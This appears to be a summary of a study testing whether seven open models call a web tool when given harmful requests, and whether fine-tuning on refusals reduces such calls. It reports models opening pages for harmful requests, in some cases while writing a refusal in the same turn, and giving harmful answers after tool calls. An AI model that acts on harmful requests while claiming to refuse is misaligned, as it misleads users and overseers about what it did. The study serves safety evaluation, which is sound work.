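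Nawal and colleagues tested whether seven open models would call a tool in response to 296 plainly worded harmful requests. Each request came with a web address that the model could open. The models opened it for between 8% and 90% of the harmful requests, and for at least 95% of harmless requests to summarise the same pages. In 33.6% of the cases where a model opened the page for a harmful request, it also wrote a refusal in the same turn.

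Opening a page is harmless by itself, so the researchers also judged the final answers. On average, 74.5% of the answers given after a tool call were harmful. Mistral-7B rarely opened a page but often gave a harmful answer without opening one, so judging it only by its calls would make it seem much safer than it was.

Fine-tuning on 80 written refusals and 80 ordinary answers, none containing tool calls, reduced tool calls for harmful requests by 20 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B, 55 in Hermes 3 and 62 in Mistral-Nemo. The harmful requests used in training didn't overlap with those in the test. The models kept using the tool for 95–99% of harmless requests, so they hadn't just learned to avoid it, but they still called it for roughly 28–51% of harmful ones.

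The other four models gave no clear result. Llama 3.2 3B made fewer harmful calls but used the tool for only 81% of harmless requests. Granite 3.1 and Mistral-7B stopped using the tool for harmless requests, and Qwen2.5-7B produced strings of repeated tool-call symbols. Nawal and colleagues trained each model only once, with the same settings for all seven, so milder settings might have worked for some of these four.
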